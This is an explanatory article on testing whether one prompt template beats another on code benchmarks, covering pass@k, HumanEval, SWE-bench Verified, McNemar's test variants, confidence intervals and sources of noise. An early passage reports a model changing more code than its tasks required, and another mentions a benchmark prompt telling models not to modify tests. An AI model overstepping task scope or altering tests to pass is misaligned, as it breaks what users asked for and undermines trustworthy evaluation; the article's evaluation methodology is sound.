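# Testing whether one prompt template beats another on code-generation benchmarks

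## Prompt templates, code benchmarks and what a pass rate measures

A prompt template is fixed text with a gap in it. An evaluator puts a programming problem into the gap, sends the text to a large language model, and gets a program back. One template may contain only a plain request for code, while another adds worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The general idea behind such an addition is called a prompting technique, and many templates can use the same technique.

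Researchers compare templates by running each one on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically graded problems, and counting how many the model solves. The gaps they report are often a few percentage points, and many of the benchmarks have a few hundred problems or fewer. On a benchmark of 164 problems, a gap of 4 percentage points is six or seven problems, which could be due to a real advantage or to luck.

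The wording of a prompt can affect benchmark scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a case on FrontierCode, a set of 150 software tasks. At high effort settings, the model lost points because it kept changing more of the code than the task required. Adding a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered the performance on most of the affected tasks. Some template effects are therefore real, but it is hard to tell them from noise.

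### From template to verdict

Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026) built 27 templates for *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, and their procedure is fairly typical of such tests. Each prompt had two parts. The system message, which holds standing instructions, was empty or gave the model a persona, such as a senior Python developer. The user message combined a sentence about urgency (in some templates), instructions about the output format, and the opening of the function that the model had to write. Only the function's opening changed from problem to problem.

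The model replies in text, and the grader needs code, so a program has to extract the code from the reply. For free-form replies, Jadhav and colleagues' extractor looked first for the marks that conventionally set off a code block, then for anything indented like a function. Some of their templates required the reply in JSON, a structured data format. For those, it tried several ways of parsing and repairing the reply before falling back on plain text. Models that put code inside JSON often encode the line breaks twice, and an extractor that fails to undo this gives the template a pass rate near zero, whatever the quality of the code.

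The grader then runs the code against unit tests, which call the function with a given input and compare its output with the right one. The tests run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, because nobody has vetted the code. The problem counts as passed only if every test passes. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for this method over the older practice of measuring how closely a program's text resembles a reference solution. They found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did.

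A pass rate depends on the model, template, sampling settings, extractor and tests. To attribute a difference in pass rate to the template, an evaluator has to hold the other four fixed.

### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program passes all the tests. Its generalisation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k generated programs passes. One could estimate pass@k by generating exactly k programs per problem and looking, but Chen and colleagues point out that the result varies a great deal from run to run. They instead generate a larger number n for each problem, count the c programs that pass, and compute

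$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the number of ways to pick k programs that all fail, divided by the number of ways to pick any k programs. Suppose the model writes five programs for one problem and two of them pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, which is the share that passed. For k = 2, three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the formula gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The simpler calculation 1 − (1 − 0.4)² gives 0.64, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

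The pass rate depends heavily on k. In 2021, Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one program per problem, and 70.2% with 100. For a programmer who wants one answer and has no tests for choosing among a hundred, the success rate is roughly pass@1. Comparisons of templates also mostly use pass@1, and "pass rate" without further qualification means pass@1.

With one program per problem, each result is only a pass or a fail, which doesn't show how likely the model was to pass. Chen and colleagues print three of their problems on which a single program from Codex had a 90%, a 17% and a 0.5% chance of passing. A run with one try at each would most likely record a pass and two failures, and would not show that Codex might have passed the 17% problem.

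### HumanEval, HumanEval+ and SWE-bench Verified

Those problems come from HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with their paper. It has 164 Python problems, each with a function's name and inputs, a short description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. The team wrote the problems by hand because their models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published exercises.

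HumanEval has so few tests per problem that wrong programs can pass. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, give an example in which the function should return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that does not preserve order, but it still passed all the original tests. Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, which keeps the 164 problems but averages about 764 tests for each, compared with 9.6 in the original by their count. They used ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, varied these automatically to make many more, and used reference solutions to determine the correct outputs.

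The stricter tests in HumanEval+ lowered pass@k across 26 models, with the largest drop between 19.3% and 28.9% depending on k. They also changed the ranking of some models. Two open models that scored no higher than ChatGPT on HumanEval beat it on HumanEval+. The ranking of two templates could presumably change too, if one of them tends to produce code that works on easy inputs but fails on awkward ones.

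SWE-bench Verified is closer to everyday programming work. Its 500 problems come from real bug reports and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the model receives the report and the project's code, and has to edit the code. Hidden tests then check that the edit fixes the problem and breaks nothing else.

The template is a smaller part of the setup on this benchmark, because the model works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and edit files over many steps. GPT-4's score on a related set, SWE-bench Lite, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% in 2024 depending on the scaffold. A single sentence in the prompt can still affect the score. The research organisation Epoch AI runs the benchmark with a prompt that tells the model not to modify the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that without this instruction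 a model might reorganise the code sensibly, rename a function in the process, and fail.

Code benchmarks are small mostly because good problems are expensive to produce. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 candidate problems, with three people labelling each. That is about 5,100 reviews for 500 usable problems. The screening threw out 68.3% of the candidates, typically because the description was too vague or the tests could reject a correct solution. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) find that benchmarks across the field are shrinking to tens or hundreds of examples as evaluators move to specialised tasks with expert labels. Their most expensive example is a set of 510 annotated legal contracts, which cost an estimated $2 million. The newer coding benchmarks are smaller still. Anthropic reports results on FrontierCode, which has 150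 tasks, DeepSWE, which has 113, and FrontierBench, which has 74.

### How close models are to the ceiling

The best current models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of it in August 2024. The best score was 80.9% in February 2026, and in July 2026 Anthropic reported 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, averaged over five trials. That leaves about 20 of the 500 problems where a better template could raise the score.

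The last part of that climb probably doesn't measure coding skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found that about 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Epoch AI had put the share of faulty problems in the whole set at only 5–10%, but it too now labels the benchmark "Flawed". A model that fails only 20 of the 500 problems must pass at least about 60 of those 82. Either the engineers were too harsh, or the model has information that the problem descriptions lack.

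Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem text word for word on certain problems, which means that the material was in its training data. If a model can recite the fix for a problem, it will probably pass that problem under any sensible template, so the problem adds little to a comparison of two templates.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2%. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, has a section on SWE-bench Pro and two other variants but none on Verified.

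HumanEval has dropped out of such documents, and neither of Anthropic's two system cards has a section on it. Researchers still use it to study prompting, often with older models that have room to improve on it. Jadhav and colleagues' 2026 study, for example, used HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their smaller versions and o3-mini.

### Standard errors, confidence intervals and p-values

Take a template that passes 131 of HumanEval's 164 problems, or 79.9%. With 164 other problems of the same kind, the figure would have come out somewhat different. The standard error expresses how different: it is the typical distance between a measured pass rate and the rate one would get with an unlimited supply of such problems. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for pass/fail scores, where p is the pass rate and n the number of problems:

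$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here that is √(0.799 × 0.201 / 164), or 3.1 points.

The formula depends on Miller's assumption that the benchmark's problems are random draws from a much larger, unseen population of problems. This isn't literally true of HumanEval, because a team at OpenAI wrote its problems by hand. But anyone who wants to say that a template works well on coding problems in general, and not only on these 164, needs some assumption of this sort. Miller lists competing prompts among the things that evaluators can compare this way.

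A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it, here from 73.7% to 86.0%. The 95% means that if evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh problems, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. People commonly read it as a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside this particular interval, but Bowyer and colleagues note that this defines a Bayesian credible interval instead.

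Bowyer and colleagues also object to using the formula on small benchmarks. In their simulations with 100 problems, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. A model that passes every problem gets an interval of zero width, as if its true pass rate were certain to be 100%. Among the alternatives they recommend is the Wilson interval, which corrects for this. With 131 passes out of 164, the Wilson interval is 73.1% to 85.3%, and the correction moves each end by less than a percentage point. The correction matters more when there are fewer problems or the pass rate is close to 100%.

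To compare two templates, statisticians start from the null hypothesis, the assumption that both would have the same pass rate over an unlimited supply of problems. The p-value is the probability, if that assumption holds, of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With the standard methods, this happens exactly when the 95% confidence interval for the difference in pass rates excludes zero.

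The p-value is calculated by assuming that the templates are equal, so p = 0.03 doesn't mean there is a 3% chance that they are, although it is often misread that way. That chance also depends on how often new templates really help. Suppose researchers try 1,000 new templates, 100 of which make a real difference, and the test detects a real difference half the time. With a threshold of 0.05, the test will flag 50 of those 100, plus 5% of the 900 useless ones, which is 45. Nearly half of the results with p-values below 0.05 are then false alarms.

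A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data are compatible with the templates being equal. On a small benchmark, the data may be just as compatible with a difference large enough to matter, so it is also a mistake to read the result as showing that the templates are equal.

### Two templates on 164 problems

This example is invented, but its numbers are typical of those that studies report. An evaluator runs one model on a benchmark of 164 problems, once with each of two templates. Template A is a plain request for code, while template B has the model write a plan first. The model passes 131 problems (79.9%) with A and 138 (84.1%) with B.

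Since both templates faced the same problems, the evaluator can also record what happened on each one:

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 124 | 7 | 131 |
| **A fails** | 14 | 19 | 33 |
| **Total** | 138 | 26 | 164 |

B solves seven more problems than A, a lead of 4.3 percentage points. Its 95% interval, by the simple formula, runs from 78.6% to 89.7% and overlaps most of A's. The overlap does not establish whether B is better, because the intervals ignore the pairing and are calculated as if the templates had been tested on separate sets of problems. The outcome was the same under both templates on 143 of the 164 problems. B's lead comes from the other 21, of which 14 were solved only with B and 7 only with A.

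B also used 1,100 output tokens per problem, against 400 for A. Tokens are the short chunks of text that models read and write, and companies bill for model use by the token. Is B the better template?

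## Testing paired pass/fail results from one run

In the example, 143 problems had the same outcome under both templates. They don't help decide which template is better, because each adds the same amount to both totals, and B would still lead by seven without them.

The same cancellation happens in the true pass rates, the ones the model would have over an unlimited supply of problems. B's true rate is the chance that the model solves a new problem under both templates, plus the chance that it solves the problem under B alone. A's true rate has the same first part, so it drops out of the difference:

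$$\text{rate}_B-\text{rate}_A=(p_{\text{both}}+p_{\text{B only}})-(p_{\text{both}}+p_{\text{A only}})=p_{\text{B only}}-p_{\text{A only}}$$

A problem is discordant if the model solves it under one template and fails it under the other. If the templates are equally good, a discordant problem is as likely to be solved under A as under B. The example has 21 discordant problems, 14 solved under B and 7 under A. The p-value is the probability that 21 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as 14 to 7. This is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947.

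How strongly a seven-problem lead favors one template depends on how many problems only the other template solved. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an invented case of 20 tasks, in which a new method fixes eight of the baseline's failures and breaks one of its successes. The p-value for this 8-to-1 split is 0.039, while a 14-to-7 split, which is also a lead of seven, has a p-value of 0.19. Adding 144 tasks on which the two methods agree would shrink the lead in the invented case from 35 percentage points to 4.3 but leave its p-value at 0.039.

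### Four versions of McNemar's test

Let b be the number of problems the model solves only under A, and c the number it solves only under B. In the example, b is 7 and c is 14.

The exact version counts sequences of tosses. Twenty-one tosses have 2²¹ = 2,097,152 equally likely sequences, and 198,440 of these give A seven problems or fewer, which is 9.5%. An equally large lead for A would also have counted as a difference, so the evaluator doubles the figure and gets p = 0.19. In general,

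$$p_{\text{exact}}=2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

When b and c are equal, the sum overshoots and p is simply 1.

The chi-squared version replaces the counting with a normal curve. In n fair tosses, B wins n/2 on average, with a standard deviation of √n/2. Dividing B's excess over n/2 by that standard deviation gives

$$z=\frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}},\qquad \chi^2=z^2=\frac{(c-b)^2}{b+c}$$

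For 14 against 7, z is 7/√21 = 1.53 and χ² is 2.33, so p = 0.13. Jadhav and colleagues used this version to compare their templates on HumanEval+.

The gap between 0.19 and 0.13 arises because tosses come in whole numbers and the normal curve is smooth. To cover "14 or more", the area under the curve should start at 13.5. The continuity correction makes this adjustment by taking one off the difference:

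$$\chi^2=\frac{(|c-b|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

With the correction, the example gives 36/21 = 1.71 and p = 0.19, nearly the same as the exact test. The correction made sense when the exact sum was tedious to work out by hand. It is still used, for example in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026).

The mid-p version starts from the exact one but counts only half the probability of the result that actually occurred:

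$$p_{\text{mid}}=p_{\text{exact}}-\binom{b+c}{b}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}$$

If each of the 21 problems were equally likely to favor either template, B would win exactly 14 of them 5.5% of the time. The mid-p adjustment subtracts half of that probability from each tail, which lowers the two-sided p-value from 0.189 to 0.134.

B's lead is therefore not significant under any of the four versions. They would have disagreed if just one of A's seven problems had gone to B instead, for a lead of nine problems (5.5 points):

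| Version | p for 14 against 7 | p for 15 against 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.19 | 0.078 |
| Chi-squared with continuity correction | 0.19 | 0.081 |
| Mid-p | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| Chi-squared | 0.13 | 0.0495 |

If 15 tasks pass only with one template and 6 pass only with the other, the difference can be significant or not depending on which version of the test the evaluator uses. Choosing the version before seeing the results prevents the evaluator from picking the one that gives the preferred answer.

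Even on large benchmarks, the chi-squared and exact versions of the test can fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives an example from a public leaderboard, where two models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The chi-squared version gives p = 0.049 and the exact version gives p = 0.054.

### Choosing a version

If the templates are equally good, the exact version is guaranteed to give a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The rate is often much lower because only certain p-values are possible. With 21 discordant problems, the p-value drops from 0.078 for a 15–6 split to 0.027 for a 16–5 split. An evaluator who requires p below 0.05 is therefore using a threshold of 0.027, and will miss some real differences as a result.

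In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated false-alarm rates for 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and equal true rates. The exact version averaged 2.0% and the corrected chi-squared version 1.9%, against a nominal 5%. These averages make both versions look somewhat worse than they would be in practice, because many of the scenarios have true rates near 0% or 100%, where discordant pairs are rare. But even with 65 to 100 pairs, the exact version averaged only 2.6%.

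The plain chi-squared version had an average false-alarm rate of 4.3%. Its rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never higher than 5.37%. Mid-p averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%, although it isn't guaranteed to stay within that limit. Fagerland and colleagues recommend mid-p, or plain chi-squared if a rate slightly above 5% is acceptable. They advise against the other two versions in every situation.

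The comparison also included an exact unconditional test, which accounts for the number of discordant problems varying from one problem set to another. It is the only one of the five methods that uses the agreeing pairs. It did about as well as mid-p but is much harder to compute.

The choice of test version matters less on bigger benchmarks. In Kotawala's simulations of 500-question comparisons, every version had a false-alarm rate within 1.1 percentage points of 5%. When there was a true difference that a test should detect 80% of the time, the exact and corrected versions detected it 76% of the time, and the plain chi-squared and mid-p versions detected it 79% of the time.

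The Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact version of McNemar's test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected chi-squared version above that, both of which Fagerland and colleagues reject. An evaluator who gets a significant result from the library can trust the false-alarm rate, but real improvements are harder to detect. On a small benchmark, that drawback outweighs the added safety.

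### Why an unpaired test is the wrong one

Many evaluators would compare 79.9% with 84.1% directly, using the standard error of each. The usual formula for two independent pass rates adds the squares of the standard errors:

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2}=\sqrt{3.13^2+2.85^2}=4.2\text{ points}$$

B's lead of 4.3 points is about one standard error, so p = 0.31.

The formula would be right if A and B had faced separate sets of problems. B might then have led because its set was easier, and the standard error has to allow for that. Here both templates faced the same set, and a hard problem tends to pull both of them down. Miller gives the paired version, which subtracts this shared part:

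$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

The correlation r between the two sets of results is 0.57 in the example, and the standard error falls to 2.8 points. An evaluator can also get it straight from the discordant counts, where N is the number of problems:

$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(c-b)^2}{N}}=\frac{\sqrt{20.7}}{164}=2.8\text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for B minus A runs from −1.2 to +9.7 points when paired and from −4.0 to +12.6 when unpaired. An evaluator using separate sets of problems would need about 382 problems for each template, 2.3 times as many, to get an interval as narrow as the paired one. Across 40 comparisons of real models, Kotawala found that an unpaired calculation required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. Pairing might well save more when both templates are used with the same model, since mostly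 the same problems will be hard for it, but that depends on how much its answers vary from run to run.

The unpaired test also gives the same p-value for very different results. With totals of 131 and 138, it gives 0.31 whether B solves seven extra problems and loses none, or only B solves 33 problems and only A solves 26. The exact paired p-value is 0.016 in the first case and above 0.4 in the second.

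An unpaired test is sometimes the only option, because a paper or leaderboard gives only the totals. Chandrahas had only the total scores of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. In an unpaired test, corrected for the number of comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas points out that using the question-by-question results could only have lowered that count, on the realistic assumption that the models tend to get the same questions wrong. Researchers who publish passes and failures for each problem let readers run the paired test themselves.

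### The six-problem limit

Readers who have only the totals can still rule out some claims. If one template passes all n discordant problems, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which is 0.0625 for five problems and 0.031 for six. With fewer than six discordant problems, the exact test therefore cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if one template passes them all.

The limit also applies to the gap in pass rates, because the gap can't be larger than the number of discordant problems. A lead of five problems could come from a split of 5 to 0, 6 to 1, 7 to 2 and so on. The 5 to 0 split has the lowest p-value, and even that is too high to be significant. So on 164 problems, a gap of fewer than six problems, or 3.7 percentage points, can't be significant under the exact test. The same six-problem minimum is 1.2 points on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, 4.0 on FrontierCode's 150, 5.3 on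 DeepSWE's 113 and 8.1 on FrontierBench's 74.

Six discordant problems are enough only if the better template solves all six, which is rare. The exact test requires a split of at least 9 to 1 with 10 discordant problems, 15 to 5 with 20, and 21 to 9 with 30. The required lead on 164 problems therefore grows with the number of discordant problems, from 3.7 points with six to 4.9, 6.1 and 7.3. In the example, B would have needed to win 16 of the 21 discordant problems, a lead of 6.7 points.

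The corrected chi-squared version also needs at least six discordant problems to reach significance, while mid-p can reach it with five and plain chi-squared with four. When four discordant problems all favor the same template, plain chi-squared gives p = 0.046, but the normal approximation fails with so few problems. The exact p-value is 0.125, the probability that four fair coin flips all land the same way.

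### The sign test, permutation, bootstrap and Bayesian methods

Evaluation papers often use tests with other names, some of which are equivalent to McNemar's test. The sign test counts the problems on which each template does better and compares the counts with what fair coin tosses would give. On pass/fail results, this is the same as McNemar's exact test.

A paired permutation test assumes that, if the templates are interchangeable, either result on a problem could equally well be labeled A or B. The evaluator randomly swaps or keeps the labels on each problem, recalculates B's lead, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the lead, in either direction, is at least as large as the observed one. Swapping labels has no effect on the 143 problems where the templates agree, and on each of the other 21 it gives A or B the win with equal probability. Checking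 every possible assignment would give the exact p-value of 0.189. Most software samples instead, because the number of assignments doubles with each problem. Chandrahas's library checks them all only for 12 items or fewer. With 10,000 random rounds, the example would usually give a p-value between 0.18 and 0.20.

The permutation test and the sign test can give different results when scores fall between pass and fail, as with partial credit or an average over several answers to each problem. The sign test uses only the direction of each difference, while the permutation test also uses its size.

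In a paired bootstrap, the evaluator randomly draws 164 problems from the original 164 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each problem keeps both of its results. After thousands of draws, the spread of B's lead shows how much it might have varied with a different set of problems. The middle 95% of the leads form a confidence interval. For the p-value, *Lost in the Request* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle email, doubles the share of draws in which the template that led on the original problems is level or behind. This gives about 0.15 for the example.

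*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows why the methods usually agree. In the coin-toss model, the variance of B's lead is the number of discordant problems, here 21. In the bootstrap, it is 20.7 because resampling keeps B's observed advantage, whereas the coin-toss model assumes a fair coin. An interval based directly on the paired standard error also uses 20.7. The difference is negligible unless one template wins nearly all of the discordant problems, and Wang argues that the result is probably significant in that case anyway.

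That last argument fails when very few problems are discordant. Suppose B solves five problems that A fails, and A solves none that B fails. No bootstrap draw can put A ahead, and a draw produces a tie only if it misses all five problems, which happens 0.6% of the time. The bootstrap p-value is therefore about 0.012, whereas the exact McNemar test gives 0.0625. *Lost in the Request* uses the exact test on its single-run results for this reason. Such cases are common enough to matter. Across the paper's 114 single-run comparisons, the median number of discordant items was 18, and 20 comparisons had fewer than ten.

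Bayesian methods instead give the probability that B is better, given the data. A simple version uses only the discordant problems and starts from the assumption that B's long-run share of them is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100%. If B wins 14 of these problems and loses 7, the probability that its long-run share is above one half is 93%. The other 7% is exactly half of the mid-p value, as it is whenever B leads.

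Bowyer and colleagues use a fuller model with three unknowns: the two pass rates and the correlation between the results. Their program draws 10,000 random combinations of these values and weights each by how well it predicts the four counts in the table of results. From the weighted draws, it computes an interval for the difference in pass rates and the probability that B is better.

Most people want a figure like 93% from a test, but it depends on the starting assumption. Assuming that all values are equally likely treats a template that wins 95% of the discordant problems as no more surprising than one that wins 52%. An evaluator who has seen dozens of prompt tweaks make no difference would start with more weight near one half and end up less confident in B.

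### How small is too small for the normal approximation

The chi-squared test and the interval of −1.2 to +9.7 both rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper by Bowyer and colleagues, advises against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred questions.

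Their evidence comes from simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size, they drew 100 true pass rates at random, generated 200 sets of results from each, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals were both too narrow. The 92.5% coverage at 100 questions comes from this experiment, in which the intervals estimated a single model's pass rate.

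Bowyer and colleagues ran a separate simulation for paired comparisons, and all the non-Bayesian intervals again had too little coverage on small benchmarks. That simulation draws the two true pass rates independently from the whole range between 0% and 100%, so they differ by 33 points on average. Two templates for one model are usually much closer. An appendix also tests fixed pass rates. When the two rates are equal, the Bayesian interval and the normal approximation have very similar coverage, and the Bayesian interval does better as the rates move apart. For two templates with similar pass rates, switching methods would therefore improve coverage much less than the main results suggest.

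Miller recommends the normal approximation for a "large number of questions" without saying how large, but applies it to a hypothetical comparison on HumanEval's 164 problems. Wang accepts it above about 100 questions. In Wang's HumanEval example, with models that solve about half the problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 points for significance, while a paired test needs about 8.

The two sides are closer than the subtitle implies. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approximation works with thousands of questions, and they deny that any fixed number separates safe benchmarks from unsafe ones. They argue that their methods are just as easy to use and perform no worse on large benchmarks, so nobody needs to find a cutoff. Miller endorses the approximation only for large sets, and Wang's derivation of the normal approximation to the sign test requires a large number of discordant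 problems. Wang's condition seems the most useful for comparing templates, because a benchmark of 500 problems with eight discordant ones is a small sample for this purpose.

More recent simulations support Bowyer and colleagues' account of the problem but not their solution. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested methods on 15 to 100 items. On paired pass/fail data, none of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The best interval was an old formula by Bonett and Price, which had fewer false alarms and better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method. For the p-value, Arawjo recommends mid-p, as Fagerland and colleagues did.

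Arawjo also found that the Bayesian method performs worse above about 125 items, a range that would include HumanEval. A likely reason is that the method spreads its 10,000 random combinations over every possible pair of pass rates. As the data become more precise, fewer combinations fit them, and the interval depends on only a few. Drawing more combinations should help, so the flaw seems to be in the program rather than in Bayesian reasoning.

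To compute the Bonett–Price interval, the evaluator adds one imaginary problem to each discordant count, making them 8 and 15, raises the total from 164 to 166, and applies the usual paired formula. The resulting interval is −1.4 to +9.8 points. This small-sample adjustment moves the lower end by about 0.2 points and the upper end by 0.1. It would matter much more with 30 problems or with four discordant ones.

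An interval should accompany the p-value because it shows how large the difference might be. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) provides a good example in its table comparing prompts, which lists an exact McNemar p-value next to a Newcombe interval, another paired interval designed for small samples. The p-value and interval can disagree near the significance threshold if they rest on different approximations. For 15 against 6, the ordinary paired interval just excludes zero, although the exact p-value is 0.078.

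### Problems that come in groups

All of these methods assume that the problems are independent. That is reasonable for HumanEval, whose problems are separate exercises, but more doubtful for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from only 12 projects. If template B suits the conventions of one large project, it may win many of that project's problems for that single reason, and a test that treats those wins as independent will overstate the evidence.

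Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which allows results within a group to be correlated. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. Kotawala grouped the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, into their 14 subjects. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten before this correction, and six after it. With only 12 or 14 groups, the correction is uncertain, but it may still be better than none. An evaluator can at least check whether B's wins all come from the same project.

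For a single run of two templates on an ordinary benchmark, mid-p with the Bonett–Price interval is the best default. Other situations call for other methods:

| What the evaluator has | What to use |
|---|---|
| One pass/fail result per problem under each template | McNemar's mid-p test and the Bonett–Price interval |
| The same, with a strict 5% limit on false alarms | McNemar's exact test |
| The same, with several dozen discordant problems | Mid-p or plain chi-squared, which nearly coincide |
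| Graded scores or averages | Paired permutation test, with a paired bootstrap interval above 100 problems |
| A need to state the probability that B is better | Bayesian paired comparison, with its starting assumption |
| Problems in related groups | Paired difference with a clustered standard error |
| Only the two pass rates | Unpaired test, after checking the six-problem limit |

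## Repeated runs and chance in the model's answers

If the evaluator ran template A again on the same 164 problems, the model would write different programs, and some problems would switch between pass and fail. *WatchPoint* (2026) measured this switching in AI agents that build web software. Two of its setups were identical until the end of the first attempt, so their first-attempt results could differ only by chance. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other. With another model, 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%) did.

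At a disagreement rate of 11.5%, two runs of template A would disagree on about 19 of the 164 problems. Templates A and B disagree on 21, so nearly all the discordant problems in the example could come from variation in the model's answers. McNemar's test and its p-value of 0.19 remain valid, because a single run of each template already includes this variation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, use the test to check whether a faster version of a model has lost accuracy, and note that one can treat the randomness of the answer as part of the random draw of the problem. Although the test is valid, an evaluator can't tell from a single run of each template how much of the noise comes from the answers, which is the part they can reduce.

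### Data noise and prediction noise

Let p_i be the chance that the model solves problem i under some template. Data noise arises because p_i varies between problems, and another set of 164 would have a different mix of easy and hard ones. Prediction noise arises because each answer is a draw that succeeds with chance p_i. The law of total variance says that the two add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{result})=\underbrace{\text{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{data noise}}+\underbrace{\text{average}_i\,[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

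Suppose a model passes half of the problems in a benchmark. If it always solves the same half, all of the variance is data noise. If it has a 50% chance of solving each problem, all of the variance is prediction noise. The total variance is 0.25 in both cases, and one run isn't enough to distinguish them.

For the difference between two templates, let d_i be B's chance of solving problem i minus A's chance. Then

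$$\text{Var}(B-A)=\text{Var}_i(d_i)+\text{average}_i\,[\,p_{A,i}(1-p_{A,i})+p_{B,i}(1-p_{B,i})\,]$$

In a paired comparison, the problem difficulty that both templates share cancels out of the data noise. Prediction noise doesn't cancel, because the model answers separately under each template. Adding the variances from the remaining data noise and the prediction noise, dividing by the number of problems, and taking the square root gives the standard error of B's lead.

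*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports results for several coding agents, each run ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. One agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. All ten runs used the same problems, so this variation is prediction noise alone. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.12 points for a single run, which includes both prediction noise and data noise. Data noise therefore accounts for √(2.12² − 1.5²), or 1.5 points, about the same as prediction noise.

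Which noise matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that B is better on these 164 problems, only prediction noise matters. If the model always gave the same answers, one run would be enough to show this, since B solved seven more. Data noise also matters if the claim is that B is better on problems like these, because the 164 are then a sample. NIST, the US standards agency, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider set of similar problems "generalized accuracy", and finds that they need different methods for estimating uncertainty.

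Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only the listed questions matter. Prompt templates are rarely in that position, because people choose them for tasks outside benchmarks such as HumanEval. Most comparisons therefore need to account for chance in both the model's answers and the selection of benchmark questions. An evaluator who repeats the runs until the averages settle learns which template is better on the benchmark, but may still be wrong about which is better for other coding tasks.

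### Which noise is larger

Wang studied both prediction noise and data noise across more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions from many benchmarks. Wang calculated the total variance of the difference between the two models in each pair, and split it into its two parts where the data included several answers per question. Prediction noise was usually larger in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers to each, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about one sixth of that from prediction noise for two models trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified.

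One exception is CRUXEval, which tests whether models can reason about what code does. Data noise was larger there when the models sampled their answers with little randomness. Another is that Llama models running on one popular inference program gave unusually consistent answers, which Wang attributes to faulty settings. The measurements cover only benchmarks that score answers for correctness, and they are not corrected for problems that are related to one another.

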